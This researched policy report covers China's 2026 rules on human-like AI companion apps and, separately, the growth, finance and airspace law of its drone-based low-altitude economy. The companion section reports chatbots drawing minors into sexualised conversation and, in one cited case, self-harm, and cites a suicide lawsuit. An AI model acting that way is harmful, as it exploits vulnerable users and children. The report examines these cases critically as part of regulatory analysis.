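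Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect a company in person. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Because small developers need app stores, these checks reach even those that regulators may never inspect in person.

Penalties set by other laws take priority. Where there are none, regulators can warn a company, order corrections and make it suspend new registrations. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can stop the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. These maximums match the ceilings the State Council set in 2021 for fines created by departmental rules, so the five agencies could not have set higher fines on their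 own. A fine of 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 dollars) is trivial for a large company, which would be hurt far more by an order to close the service.

### Uses the rules encourage

In Article 6, the agencies encourage companies to expand the use of human-like AI "in an orderly way" to spreading culture, caring for children, keeping elderly people company and supporting groups with special needs. They also back research into algorithms, software frameworks and chips. Article 28 encourages providers to test products in a government-supported sandbox.

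The demand from older people is easy to understand. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and according to Just Security more than half of them live in "empty nests", without children at home. A chatbot that talks about old films and reminds someone to take medicine could do some good, particularly when no one can visit. But loneliness makes people easier to exploit, and Article 15 requires little more than guidance, visible warnings and prompt help.

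The agencies dropped the ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives, so a widow could now have a companion that speaks like her late husband. She might find comfort in it, or she might stop seeing her friends. Article 8 would apply only if the companion did something further, such as recommending an expensive health product. Just Security describes people on the social platform Rednote mourning AI characters that they had modelled on dead relatives or partners, after the big apps announced that they would close the feature.

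The rules set a firmer limit for childcare. With a parent's consent, they allow a talking toy that tells stories to a six-year-old, but not a "virtual mother." Companies that sell such toys will have to decide how affectionate a toy can be before it starts to act like a relative.

### The big apps withdraw

Tencent removed the agent feature from Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. On 3 July ByteDance announced that it would do the same for Doubao on 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and Alibaba chose the same date for Qwen. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million.

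Chinese apps used the word *zhinengti* ("agent") both for software that carries out tasks and for characters with a name, a personality and sometimes a cloned voice. Users created many of these characters. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily that the characters' long-term memory and role settings could produce sustained emotional interaction, while the rules did not cover agents for office work or research.

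Doubao's notice gave only one reason, an adjustment of the product's functions. Experts mostly blamed the new rules. Xue thought compliance was expensive and the limits of "sustained emotional interaction" were so unclear that companies preferred to close the whole feature. Zhang pointed out that the platforms could hardly check every user-made character. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), an article in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin identify a related gap and want the rules to distinguish between direct and indirect providers. The distinction would matter if a user writes the character, one company runs the app and another supplies the model.

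ByteDance's commercial plans may have made the decision easier. In late June, it had added paid features to Doubao, mainly for office work, which probably earns more per conversation than free companion chats. ByteDance also stayed in the companion business. In its notice, it directed users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where they could create new characters.

Maoxiang "may" require age verification under its privacy policy of 15 July, according to Just Security. Its minor mode can start when users identify themselves as under age; otherwise, they or their guardians have to turn it on. In this mode, only four characters are available, all teachers or study helpers.

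Doubao gave users less than two weeks' notice of the change and let them view and save old conversations until 15 October. Beijing News found that one consumer platform had received 344 complaints about agents by 15 July. One person, who claimed to be a minor, had paid for a custom companion on another app and complained that the app had restricted it without warning. The rules forbid that kind of companion for minors, but Article 20 requires companies to announce in advance when they stop a service.

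### What reporters found in smaller apps

Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in Guangzhou, tested several companion apps in April and May 2026, after the rules came out but before they took effect. Its reporters could skip the youth mode with one tap. They found sexualised characters, suggestive conversations and intimate scenes that users had to pay to unlock. One character asked whether the user would like to be "the other woman", and another told a user who mentioned middle school that it was never too early for love.

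The newspaper's reports led to changes at three apps. On 28 May the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district said it had made EchoMe withdraw from app stores to correct its faults, and the app had not returned by 21 July. Zhumengdao, from a Shanghai company, began requiring real-name verification from adults. MoMood suspended its service on 21 May. When reporters tried MoMood again in July, minors had to enter a guardian's details and could choose only English practice or help with their mood.

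Another app, 喵呜小手机 (roughly "Meow Phone"), had changed less. Southern Metropolis Daily's follow-up found that on 15 July the app had added real-name verification, which is meant to keep sexualised content from children, but still offered many sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl, and a storyline about a romance with a younger sister. The newspaper was looking for bad cases and covered only a handful of apps, so its findings don't show how common such violations are.

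Southern Metropolis Daily on 21 July quoted Tian Feng, the head of an AI research institute, as saying that Shanghai's internet regulator had removed some 14,000 agents for breaking rules. Tian took the number as proof that platforms' own checks had failed. The companion rules had been in force for less than a week, so the regulator probably relied mainly on older rules for many of the removals. Tian gave no breakdown of what the agents had done wrong.

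Some companies are moving from apps to robots. On 30 June UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, presented a lifelike humanoid for emotional companionship, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. The company told Southern Metropolis Daily that it sells the robot to adults as a companion and "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner", and that it treats the companion rules as its minimum standard. A robot can hurt people physically as well as emotionally. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Legal Daily that such machines need an emergency stop, clear signs when the camera or microphone is on, and protection against hackers.

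### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. The list of targets published by Xinhua includes AI software that creates harmful characters and produces suggestive or vulgar content. Companions are one of many targets, which also include dangerous challenges and the sale of e-cigarettes. In the second phase, officials were to check how minors enter and leave youth modes, which is close to what Article 14 requires.

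A separate CAC campaign against the misuse of AI entered its second phase around the start of September. People's Daily Online listed its targets as false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

Regulators brought the enforcement cases published so far under other rules. On 15 September the CAC described ten recent cases, two of which involved AI chat services. In one, regulators closed a Sichuan company's mini-program because it did not label AI-generated content and had not met the safety assessment requirements. In the other, they gave a Jiangsu company a warning for giving users access to several large models without an assessment. Xinhua's account of the ten cases mentions no violation of the companion rules.

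The most recent large action, on 6 November, concerned fake celebrities. The CAC reported that platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and dealt with 3,961 accounts. Xinhua reported that some account holders had used AI to pose as famous people and win followers with emotional messages. This is emotional manipulation, but the companion rules would not normally apply because the account holders were publishing posts, not offering a companion service.

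Regulators may be enforcing the rules even though they have announced no penalties. Provincial offices review assessments only once a year, local warnings often go unpublished, and the largest platforms removed the riskiest feature before anyone could punish them for it. Yuhang acted against EchoMe before the rules took effect, so officials can act without them, which makes it harder to tell how much the rules have added.

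### Are "emotional" and "dependence" too vague?

Xue argues that people understand "emotional" differently, which makes it hard to define and supervise. The conversations are also private and one-to-one, so outsiders rarely see what went wrong. Zhang is concerned about when a company has to act, because there is no measurable standard for "inducing addiction" or for when a user's emotions have become dangerous enough to require intervention.

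Suppose an app subject to the crisis duty has 10 million users, of whom 10,000 are in real danger in a given month. Its developer can set the warning system to be sensitive, so that it recognises 90 percent of the people in danger but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. A stricter setting lowers those figures to 60 percent and 0.1 percent.

| Setting (invented figures) | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | Flagged by mistake |
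|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Strict | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,990 |

At the sensitive setting, about 11 of every 12 calls to a parent or emergency contact would be mistakes, and each would reveal something about a private conversation. At the strict setting, the company would miss 4,000 people in danger. Article 13 refers to users who "clearly" show such an intention, which suggests the strict setting, but it sets no limit on missed cases. Xin describes the same problem as balancing users' autonomy and their protection.

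The regulators have a reasonable case for acting anyway. In issuing the rules, the CAC cited risks to minors, information security, life and health, and ethics. National Business Daily cites a Chinese report from June 2025 about a chat app that led a 10-year-old girl into sexual conversation and self-harm, although she had told it her age. It also mentions an American lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, cited by Just Security, over 20 percent tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred talking only to AI. The survey cannot show that chatbots caused this preference, since lonely children may be the ones who seek them out. But waiting for better evidence would have left children with apps that reporters could easily show to be unsafe.

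A fixed number would also create problems. If the law defined dependence as three hours of use a day, a company could design its product to keep users on for two hours and fifty minutes. Someone with a disability might use a companion for longer without harm, and someone else could make a terrible decision after twenty minutes. The companion rules do use numbers where counting is easy, such as for ages, user totals and the two-hour reminder.

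Vague wording is therefore easier to defend in bans on companies' conduct than in duties that depend on a user's state of mind. An inspector can read a guilt-inducing goodbye message or a target for time online without measuring anyone's emotions. For crisis detection, companies need test cases and an acceptable error rate. In Economic Information Daily, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for supporting standards and more detailed supervision. Until those exist, cautious companies have good reason to close services that bolder competitors will keep open.

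American states have mostly chosen narrower rules that are easier to check. California requires break reminders every three hours for users known to be minors, and measures against suicide and self-harm content. It has no general ban on making adults dependent on chatbots. Just Security argues that the United States should also treat dependence as a separate risk. It warns, however, that users may move from China's big platforms to smaller apps that are slower to comply. If they do, the rules will have reduced the number of companions on the apps that regulators can monitor most easily.

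### The relation to the October guidelines

The companion rules do not implement the October guidelines. The five agencies based the rules on the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws and the regulation on protecting minors online, and issued them six months before the guidelines. The guidelines do not mention companions, and their general call for stronger AI governance adds nothing to the duties of a company like EchoMe.

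The companion rules are linked to the guidelines through the State Council's 2025 AI Plus plan, which called for faster development of "companion-type" applications. In the rules, the five agencies encouraged some of those uses and banned others. The guidelines similarly call for wider use of AI in general, on condition that it stays "safe, reliable and controllable". The companion rules set specific duties to put such a condition into practice, and a regulator can close a service that ignores them.

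The two aims can conflict in the official figures. The 70 percent adoption target for 2027 covers agents, but the State Council never said whether companion characters count as agents. If they do, removing them from Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao moved the country further from the target.

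## The low-altitude economy's size, profits and turn to caution

The October 2026 guidelines cover the low-altitude economy in one sentence, which makes its growth conditional on safety. The industry is already large, but estimates of its size in 2025 range from 561.5 billion yuan (about 83 billion dollars) to 1.5 trillion yuan. Most of its companies make aircraft, while the flights with the clearest customers are routine jobs such as spraying crops. Local governments have promoted airports and factories for years, and a few now pay for flights instead.

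### From components to landing sites

In *Taking Off*, a National University of Singapore brief, Kong (2026) writes that "low altitude" usually means up to 1,000 metres above the ground, or 3,000 metres where terrain or local needs require it. In *城市低空经济50强再洗牌*, 淡 and 刘 (2026) divide the business into infrastructure (such as landing sites and communications networks), aircraft manufacturing, flight operations, and flight support services. They count 76,100 companies at the end of 2025, 21.9 percent more than a year earlier. Aircraft makers were 86.1 percent of the total, up from 79.1 percent five years before.

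Kong says Beijing wants higher productivity, more modern services and stronger technology. Economic Daily reports that drones inspect oil and gas pipelines in Yulin, an energy and farming city in Shaanxi, and carry medical supplies on 32 regular routes in Zigong, in Sichuan. If one operator with a drone can check a pipeline that used to occupy a whole crew, that is the kind of productivity gain the guidelines are meant to produce.

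China also has an industrial advantage, because its suppliers of batteries and electronics for cars and phones can serve drone makers too. Chinese firms have 74 percent of the world market for consumer drones, an official of the World UAV Federation told the Russian news agency Sputnik. But for larger aircraft, Economic Daily puts the domestic share of core components below 30 percent, and dependence on foreign suppliers for high-performance motors and their controls at 70 percent or more. This dependence gives officials who worry about export controls a second reason to support the industry.

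### The sentence and its predecessors

Measure 7 of the guidelines, in Xinhua's text, ends with an instruction to officials to "promote the healthy and orderly development" of the low-altitude economy and commercial spaceflight "on the premise of ensuring safety". "Healthy and orderly" is a stock phrase in Chinese economic policy for growth without gluts, scams or price wars. The safety condition is less routine, but the sentence includes no test of when safety is ensured and no power to ground an aircraft. That power has to come from aviation law.

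The low-altitude economy is not among the strategic emerging industries whose growth officials are to "accelerate" under the same measure. Aerospace is on the list, and some low-altitude manufacturers could claim to be part of that industry.

Some readers see a move from "fostering" the industry to keeping it "healthy and orderly". The official wording since 2024 only partly supports this.

| Date | Document | What it calls for |
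|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Government work report | Building new growth engines, including the low-altitude economy |
| March 2025 | Government work report | "Safe and healthy" development |
| March 2026 | Government work report | An "emerging pillar industry" |
| March 2026 | Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan | "Healthy and orderly" development |
| October 2026 | The guidelines | "Healthy and orderly" development, provided that safety is ensured |

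The government has kept its ambition for the sector but attached more conditions to it. The premier had already added "safe" in 2025. A year later the government promoted the sector to a pillar industry, meaning one large enough to contribute noticeably to growth, in the same month that the five-year plan called for order. Local officials acted on the promotion at once. 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *关于公布重庆市低空产业链产品名录（2025年版）的通知* (2026), a notice of 16 March from Chongqing's industry commission, cites the central decision to build such a pillar as the reason for publishing a catalogue of local products. On 26 August, six weeks before the guidelines appeared, MIIT again called for faster work on building the pillar industry. Measure 7 is titled "foster and expand emerging industries".

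Changes in the bureaucracy are evidence of growing caution. The NDRC set up a department for developing the low-altitude economy in December 2024, and the CAAC, the aviation regulator, opened a department for low-altitude safety in May 2026. Xinhua's low-altitude research institute wrote in November that companies had carried out a round of safety self-inspections and that regulators had become noticeably stricter.

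Beijing News also took the sentence as a warning, though mainly to rocket companies. It linked the condition to the space agency's rule that quality and safety must come before schedules. A safety official at Deep Blue Aerospace, which is developing reusable rockets, told the newspaper that technical urgency could not override safety, but almost any company would have said so the day after the guidelines appeared.

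### How large is it?

*中国低空经济发展研究报告（2026）*, an industry report, put China's low-altitude economy at 715.12 billion yuan in 2025, up 16.8 percent, according to Economic Daily. The CAAC's figure for the same year is more than twice as large. The report came from a conference that opened in Zigong on 14 October 2026, according to Mianyang's news site.

| Source | 2025, billion yuan | What it counts |
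|---|---|---|
| World UAV Federation | 296.1 | The output of the drone industry alone |
| iiMedia, a commercial data firm | 561.5 (forecast) | Crewed and uncrewed flight at low height, and the related fields it stimulates |
| 2026 industry report | 715.12 | Probably drones for the most part |
| CAAC | 1,500 | The whole industry chain, from components to uses such as delivery, tourism and rescue |

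The entry for the industry report is an inference. Economic Daily does not name the publisher, but CCID Consulting, a firm under an MIIT research institute, issued a report with the same title in 2024, and Kong notes that CCID's estimates mainly involve drones. The figure from iiMedia (艾媒咨询) appears in its report *2025-2026年中国低空经济市场发展趋势洞察报告*.

The measured size of the industry depends heavily on which sales are counted. For example, a parts maker might sell 4,000 yuan of components to a drone maker, which sells the finished drone for 10,000 yuan to a spraying company, which bills farmers 30,000 yuan over a season. Counting only the drone gives 10,000 yuan, and adding the spraying gives 40,000. Adding up every sale along the chain gives 44,000, because the components are counted twice. "Whole industry chain" could mean either of the last two, and Economic Daily does not explain how the CAAC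 calculated its figure.

The CAAC's figure of 1.5 trillion yuan may be a forecast rather than a count. Kong cites it as a projection made in 2024, but by August 2026 Economic Daily was reporting the same number as the market's actual size at the end of 2025. Industries seldom match a forecast exactly, so the regulator or the newspapers probably kept using the old number. 淡 and 刘 give the CAAC's forecast of 3.5 trillion yuan for 2035 and describe average annual growth of more than 30 percent. But growing from 1.5 to 3.5 trillion in ten years takes just under 9 percent a year, and growth of 30 percent would produce more than 20 trillion.

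The lower estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 edition of the report. Growth of 16.8 percent to 715.12 billion yuan in 2025 implies about 612 billion in 2024. But the 2024 edition estimated 670 billion for that year and forecast 860 billion for 2025, according to a survey by the Shanghai office of Japan's Aichi Prefecture. Against those figures, the industry grew by less than 7 percent in 2025 and fell 17 percent short of the forecast. Either growth was lower than expected or the researchers changed what they count.

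Shenzhen's figures provide a rough check on these estimates. Yicai reports that the city, which 淡 and 刘 rank first in the country, had 35 billion yuan of value added in 2025 from low-altitude and related aerospace business. Value added is smaller than sales because it excludes purchases from suppliers, but 1.5 trillion yuan is still about 43 times Shenzhen's figure, which makes the lower estimates easier to believe.

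### Building ahead of demand

More than 20 provinces have made the low-altitude economy a priority industry, according to Xinhua, and 淡 and 刘 found it in the new five-year plans of all 31 mainland provincial-level governments. Kong lists some of their targets for annual output: 300 billion yuan in Guangdong and 30 billion in Hainan by 2026, and 100 billion in Beijing and 50 billion in Shanghai by 2027. Those four targets add up to two-thirds of the industry report's total for the whole country in 2025. Beijing set its target even though it is the only Chinese city where all the airspace is controlled.

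Ma Jian, who heads a Beijing institute that helped compile a ranking of counties, explained the enthusiasm to National Business Daily. Any county with airspace can develop the industry, Ma said, just as any place where people needed homes could build them in the property boom. Ma meant this as encouragement, but a county can have unused airspace without anyone wanting to pay for a flight. The property boom also left many local governments with debts that new industries are now supposed to help them outgrow.

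Borrowing has already become easier. Since December 2024, local governments have been able to use special bonds, which they issue for particular projects, as start-up capital for low-altitude infrastructure. In August 2026 the rating agency Dagong wrote that the revised aviation law would expand this source of funding and give a clear new line of business to local financing vehicles, the companies governments use to borrow off their own books. Lenders also take on the risk of too little air traffic, because landing sites earn money only if aircraft use them.

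Existing facilities are often underused. The survey of 1,857 counties behind Ma's ranking found that officials emphasized airports over small landing points, that local standards differed, and that general airports, which serve small aircraft instead of airlines, had few flights. It recommended one main airport with a network of simple landing points around it. In November, Economic Daily reported that different places had built duplicate landing sites, drone docks and charging equipment with incompatible specifications. A delivery company that expands into another province may therefore have to adapt its aircraft or pay for new docks.

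At the end of 2025, Guangdong had more than 3,500 approved landing sites and just over 4,000 commercial drones connected to its provincial flight platform. Some drones may not be connected, and helicopters also use the sites, but almost one site per drone suggests that construction has outpaced traffic. National figures also suggest light use. China had 3.287 million registered drones at the end of 2025, which flew 45.3 million hours that year. Economic Daily emphasises that hours grew by 69.9 percent and the number of drones by 51 percent. That is progress, but the average was still less than 14 hours per drone. Hobbyists own many of the drones, so working drones fly more than that.

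Local officials were still recruiting investors in late November, despite the guidelines' threat to punish officials for blind investment. On 25 November Shifang, a small city in Sichuan, sought investors for 14 low-altitude projects worth almost 17.7 billion yuan at a drone conference, National Business Daily reported. Eleven of them, worth 15.3 billion, are for manufacturing, from cargo drones to the assembly of eVTOLs, the electric aircraft that most air taxi companies use. Much of the money may never arrive, but the projects would add factories to the part of the industry that already has the most companies.

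Small cities do sometimes attract low-altitude companies. Zigong was not an aviation centre, but the government chose it as one of the first test zones for civilian drones, and 13 aircraft makers have since moved in. Few places will get the same permission. In Guangdong, more than 90 percent of low-altitude companies and output are in the nine cities of the Pearl River Delta, close to parts suppliers and engineers.

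### Which flights pay

Zhu Keli, the head of a low-altitude research institute in southern China, told Xinhua that many uses are still demonstrations and some way from stable profit. At a closed meeting in Liangping, a district of Chongqing, one company said that a considerable share of the roughly 130 low-altitude uses the industry has catalogued would not survive without government subsidies.

The industry replies that critics lump together very different kinds of flight. In the study Yicai reported, the Guangdong researchers found that delivery and crop spraying already operate commercially at scale, while passenger flights and tourism are still at the pilot stage. In 2025 the province had more than 800,000 delivery flights. Drones sprayed about 2.7 million hectares there, counting repeat passes, and inspected over 180,000 kilometres of power lines.

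Investment analysts make a similar distinction. *低空经济升格国家战略 EVTOL与工业无人机双轨加速* (2026), published on the investors' website 中财网, summarises a research note without naming its author. The note describes the profit model for crop spraying and power-line inspection as clear. Another note summarised on the site predicts that farm inspection, energy surveying and emergency rescue will become profitable first, because customers have an obvious reason to pay and can measure the benefit. It forecasts that operations will bring in 39.5 percent of the industry's revenue in 2035, up from 15.4 percent in 2025. Neither summary includes any operator's profit, and brokers have a financial interest in selling shares.

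Recruitment data give some independent support for the shift towards operations. Liepin, a job site, found that new low-altitude job advertisements rose by 67.6 percent in the year to June 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily. They rose by 90 percent in infrastructure and services and by 60 percent in manufacturing, the slowest-growing of the four branches.

The commercial case for spraying is strong because a farmer can compare the price with the cost of labour and see the result at harvest. The case for inspection is similar when the customer is a power company that would otherwise send people up towers. Delivery depends more on distance. Experts at the Liangping meeting expected cargo drones to become profitable first on routes of 300 to 500 kilometres, since vans do better on shorter trips and technology and safety limit longer ones. If they are right, many of the routes that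 cities announce are too short, unless water or mountains slow the van down. Even among the islands of Zhoushan, where drones have a natural advantage, 33 routes share about 38 flights a day.

Rescue is the hardest case to judge by profit, because aircraft have to be kept ready on days when nobody needs them, and a government or hospital will usually pay for the service. Sichuan Tuofeng General Aviation and Chongqing University are developing a hybrid ambulance aircraft with a range of 800 kilometres. They aim for overall running costs of about a quarter of a helicopter's, but the aircraft is not yet in service.

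Economic Daily calls on governments to buy such services openly, along with surveying and the inspection of public facilities. This would be ordinary purchasing if the drone does a necessary job better or more cheaply than people on the ground, but a subsidy if officials order flights mainly to keep an operator in business. The accounts won't show the difference unless someone records what the old method cost.

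Another argument for starting with routine work in thinly populated places is safety. Ma says a drone that fails over farmland does less harm than one that fails over a crowded street, and wants counties to develop safety standards that cities can later copy. The same argument favours cargo over passengers. At a July trade fair in Shanghai, a manager at AutoFlight, which makes both cargo and passenger eVTOLs, expected freight and firefighting to come first and to build up flight data.

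### Liangping pays for flying

Liangping has a general aviation airport of about 130 hectares and access to some 8,000 square kilometres of airspace. Xinhua's research institute cites it as an example of how local support is changing. Under its "1+4" policy, the district has shifted its emphasis from attracting projects to getting aircraft flying and keeping services running. It now supports shared platforms, research and infrastructure instead of rewarding fixed investment, with up to 10 million yuan for an innovation platform. The policy also partly replaces direct grants with finance, including a 50-billion-yuan credit line for the whole industry chain, help with interest payments, and trial subsidies for insurance.

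The institute argues that paying for flights tests a business better than a one-off reward for a building, because the operator has to keep flying to receive the money. This is partly right, since a company can collect a construction grant and then leave the hangar empty. But an operator paid by the flight can send up half-empty drones, and the institute gives no rate per flight and no rule on what the aircraft must carry. Liangping also still supports infrastructure, so it has only partly moved away from the old approach.

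The district's operations centre, which it built with the drone maker Chengdu Zongheng, combines more than 70 tasks from over ten government departments into one network of routes. Suppose the forestry, water, planning and environment offices each pay 1,000 yuan to photograph the same valley. One flight with better cameras might serve all four for 1,600 yuan, a saving of 60 percent. The institute reports the same percentage reduction in cost per flight for Liangping, with equipment in use more than 85 percent of the time. The centre's approach suggests that completed inspections are a better basis for payment than flights, because a subsidy for every flight would reward the four separate trips instead of the shared one.

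These figures come from promoters. Xinhua's website started the low-altitude competition that held its final in Liangping, and Xinhua's institute wrote up the meeting held alongside it. The institute gives no starting costs, so nobody can check the 60 percent figure. Its two newsletters also differ about a drone factory that Liangping is building with a state-owned company. On 3 November, the institute wrote that the district could mass-produce medium and large drones. On 12 November, it wrote that the factory would be able to do so once complete, and that the first drones would soon leave the line.

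The second newsletter also acknowledges that engines, avionics, flight controls and composite materials for the Liangping drones still come mostly from elsewhere, and that many companies in the local cluster have registered there without moving their work. The institute advises most counties to specialise in something narrower than whole-aircraft manufacturing, such as testing or a single type of component, instead of competing for factories. Economic Daily goes further and suggests that places with difficult terrain use drones to make public services cheaper, and that they need not always try to attract an industry.

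## The revised Civil Aviation Law and the control of drones

Aviation law gives the guidelines' safety condition its force. China's legislature revised the Civil Aviation Law on 27 December 2025, and the revision took effect on 1 July 2026. Xinhua reported that the revised law was the first national law to name the low-altitude economy. It obliges officials to accommodate the industry. However, most of the rules drone operators follow day to day are in regulations from 2024, and the armed forces still have a large say in who may fly where.

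### What the law contains

The first draft, from February 2025, required officials to consider the low-altitude economy when dividing up airspace. Legislators, companies and local governments wanted the law to do more, according to the official gazette of the National People's Congress, so the second draft added a chapter on promoting development. The third draft added the clauses on certifying and identifying drones. China Daily's *Amended statute focuses on drone safety* (2025) presented the amended law mainly as tighter oversight, while Chinese business coverage has focused on the promotion chapter.

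In CTILS's *China's Civil Aviation Law Revisions for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), the law firm King & Wood Mallesons analyses the revised law's main articles. Under Article 74, whoever divides up airspace must take account of civil aviation, national defence, the low-altitude economy and the public interest. The article does not rank these considerations or give any company a right to a route. At the final reading, a member of the Standing Committee had the word "safe" added to the article's description of how airspace should be used.

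Article 225 directs the state to allocate low-altitude airspace better, promote digital platforms for supervising flights, and adapt certification and flight management to the industry. Ministries and provincial governments are to write development plans "as needed". The article sets no deadlines, so it works much like the opinions that the State Council issues to officials, even though it is part of a law. Article 61 is more concrete and requires airports to have the equipment and ability to detect and stop intruding drones.

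Two articles on Xinhua's website, from October and November, list four innovations in the revised law, but only two of the four match the official record.

| Press claim | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| A chapter on promoting development | Correct |
| Unique identification codes for drones | Correct (Article 34), but the 2024 drone regulations already required them |
| Graded management of airspace below 300 metres | Absent from the gazette's four reports on the bill and from the law firm's analysis; a 2023 classification of airspace uses this height |
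| Filing in place of some case-by-case approvals | Absent from the same documents; the 2024 regulations already allow it on fixed routes |

The CAAC's 2023 classification sorts airspace into seven classes, five controlled and two, G and W, uncontrolled. Class G is mainly airspace below 300 metres that is not near an airport, and class W is the part of class G below 120 metres where small drones can fly. The journalists probably merged these rules with the new law. The rating agency Dagong was more careful in August. It cited media and legal commentary as its source for the move towards graded opening, and wrote that detailed standards for classifying low-altitude airspace were still to come.

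### Who controls the airspace

China's airspace system developed with the military managing most of the sky and setting aside parts for civil aviation, the reverse of the arrangement in most countries. Under the Basic Rules of Flight, the air force organises flight control nationwide, and civil controllers direct traffic on the airways and around civil airports. A Party body, the Central Air Traffic Management Commission, sets policy for both.

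The CAAC can therefore certify a drone and license its operator, but neither it nor a city that has built landing sites can open a route by itself. The revised law confirms this arrangement. According to the gazette, a clause added in December gives the "national air traffic management body" the power to manage all airspace and make rules for it. NPC Observer's *Civil Aviation Law of the People’s Republic of China* names the Ministry of Transport and the CAAC as the main drafters, and neither could have changed the military's powers.

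The military has good reasons to want control. Air defence depends on knowing which aircraft belong in the sky, and fighters and helicopters also train at low altitude. But the arrangement gives controllers little reason to approve a delivery flight, because they lose nothing by refusing and may have to answer for a crash if they approve it. Sun Weiguo, a former deputy head of a bureau in the office that served the central airspace commission, made a similar criticism at an aviation law forum in October. According to Science and Technology Daily, Sun said that airspace is a resource like land or sea, yet officials still allocate it as in a planned economy. Sun also warned that people who fear taking responsibility should not use safety as a shield.

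As a result, companies have too little usable airspace, and what they have is scattered. Researchers cited by CTILS found that only 40 percent of Guangdong's airspace suited low-altitude flight, and that this airspace overlapped by just 25 percent with the places where users most wanted to fly.

Some provinces have since opened far more airspace. On 14 May 2026, Hunan enlarged the area where small drones can fly without applying from 43 percent of the province to 75.5 percent. In the city of Changsha, the share rose from under 0.5 percent to 82.9 percent, Hunan TV reported. Hunan made the change seven weeks before the revised law took effect, which suggests that the airspace authorities could act without it.

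### One delivery flight, approved or filed

The 2024 regulations require an application for drone flights whose instructions are relayed through phone masts or the internet, even if the whole route is in open airspace. Delivery companies usually control their drones this way. For example, a company would have to apply to carry blood samples 12 kilometres from a rural clinic to a county hospital using a drone that weighs 20 kilograms at take-off, flies at 100 metres and is controlled over the mobile phone network.

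Before 2024, drone companies generally had to follow rules written in 2003 for small crewed aircraft. They applied for temporary airspace at least seven working days ahead, then submitted a flight plan by 3 p.m. on the day before the flight. The 2024 regulations shortened this process and created a second procedure for regular routes.

| Stage | Case-by-case approval | Standing approval with filing |
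|---|---|---|
| Getting permission | Apply by noon the day before; controllers answer by 9 p.m. | Apply once for regular flights in a fixed area |
| Each later day | Apply again | File the flight plan by noon the day before |
| An hour before take-off | Report readiness and wait for confirmation | The same |
| In the air | Stay in contact and obey controllers | The same |
| After landing | Report that the flight has ended | The same |

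With a standing approval, the blood company no longer risks a refusal every evening, so it can sign a year's contract with the hospital. It still has to know by noon what it will fly the next day. It can file a flight for every hour and cancel those it does not need, but the empty slots take up airspace that someone else could have used.

If a route crosses from one control area into another, the application goes to a higher authority. Yang Yi, the founder of a Beijing drone company, told the October forum that local procedures differ widely and that operators working across regions still have to apply repeatedly. Yang wants one national standard for filing and approval.

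Neither the gazette nor the law firm's analysis describes any change to these steps in the revised law. Faster procedures have come from local trials. In Liangping, the Chongqing district that pays for flights, operators can fly at heights up to 5,100 metres as soon as controllers have reviewed their application. Xinhua's research institute reports that the district is also testing "file and fly", which lets operators fly without waiting for a review, below 2,100 metres in an area of 400 square kilometres. That is about 5 percent of the airspace available to the district. Shanghai and Sichuan have tried letting drone users scan a code to get permission, and the police are promoting this method elsewhere.

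### Weight classes and pilots

The 2023 drone regulations, which took effect in January 2024, divide drones into five classes, mainly by weight. Duties increase with the harm a drone could cause if it fell.

| Class | Main limits | Pilot's licence | Certified design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 0.25 kg empty; flies no higher than 50 m or faster than 40 km/h | No | No |
| Light | Up to 4 kg empty and 7 kg at take-off; no faster than 100 km/h | No, but training for controlled airspace | No |
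| Small | Up to 15 kg empty and 25 kg at take-off | Yes | No |
| Medium | Up to 150 kg at take-off | Yes | Yes |
| Large | Over 150 kg at take-off | Yes | Yes |

Most camera drones are micro or light. People who spray crops with ordinary farm drones need an operating certificate from the manufacturer's training course instead of a licence.

Drones in the first three classes can fly without an application in open airspace, which extends no higher than 120 metres above the ground. The airspace above airports, borders, military sites, power stations, railways and many other places is controlled at every height. Wang Qiang, a police official, summarised the procedure in July as register, check and apply. According to Science and Technology Daily, an owner first registers the drone under a real name on UOM, the CAAC's national platform. Before each flight, the pilot checks whether the area is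 blue on the official map and, if it is not, applies through UOM.

### Identification and controls at the factory

Since 1 May 2026, two mandatory national standards have made unregistered flying harder. Owners must register and activate a drone before it will fly, and newly made drones must broadcast their identity and position. A police officer in Nanchang told Jiangxi Daily that these requirements make it possible to see who is flying, where and how.

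A third standard, on unique product codes, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and MIIT is in charge of enforcing it, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Like a car's chassis number, the code stays with the drone when the owner sells it. Manufacturers must put it on the body and the packaging, and the drone must broadcast it. If a crashed drone's radio no longer works, investigators could still use the code on its body to trace it through the manufacturer.

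On 5 November an MIIT official interpreted the guidelines' safety condition on state television, saying that safety comes first in the low-altitude economy and that control of drone risks should begin with manufacturing, supported by laws and standards. National Business Daily also reported the ministry's sequence for introducing new uses: cargo before passengers, separate airspace before shared airspace, and outer suburbs before city centres. The mandatory standards, rather than this statement, create duties for manufacturers.

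Factory controls are efficient because one software change at a large manufacturer can stop millions of drones from taking off next to a runway. They are less effective against people who modify their drones. A six-month police campaign that began in December 2025 targeted people who crack the software limits, as well as pilots who flew too high or entered flight paths and airport no-fly zones. The police said the campaign had effectively curbed such flights but did not give figures.

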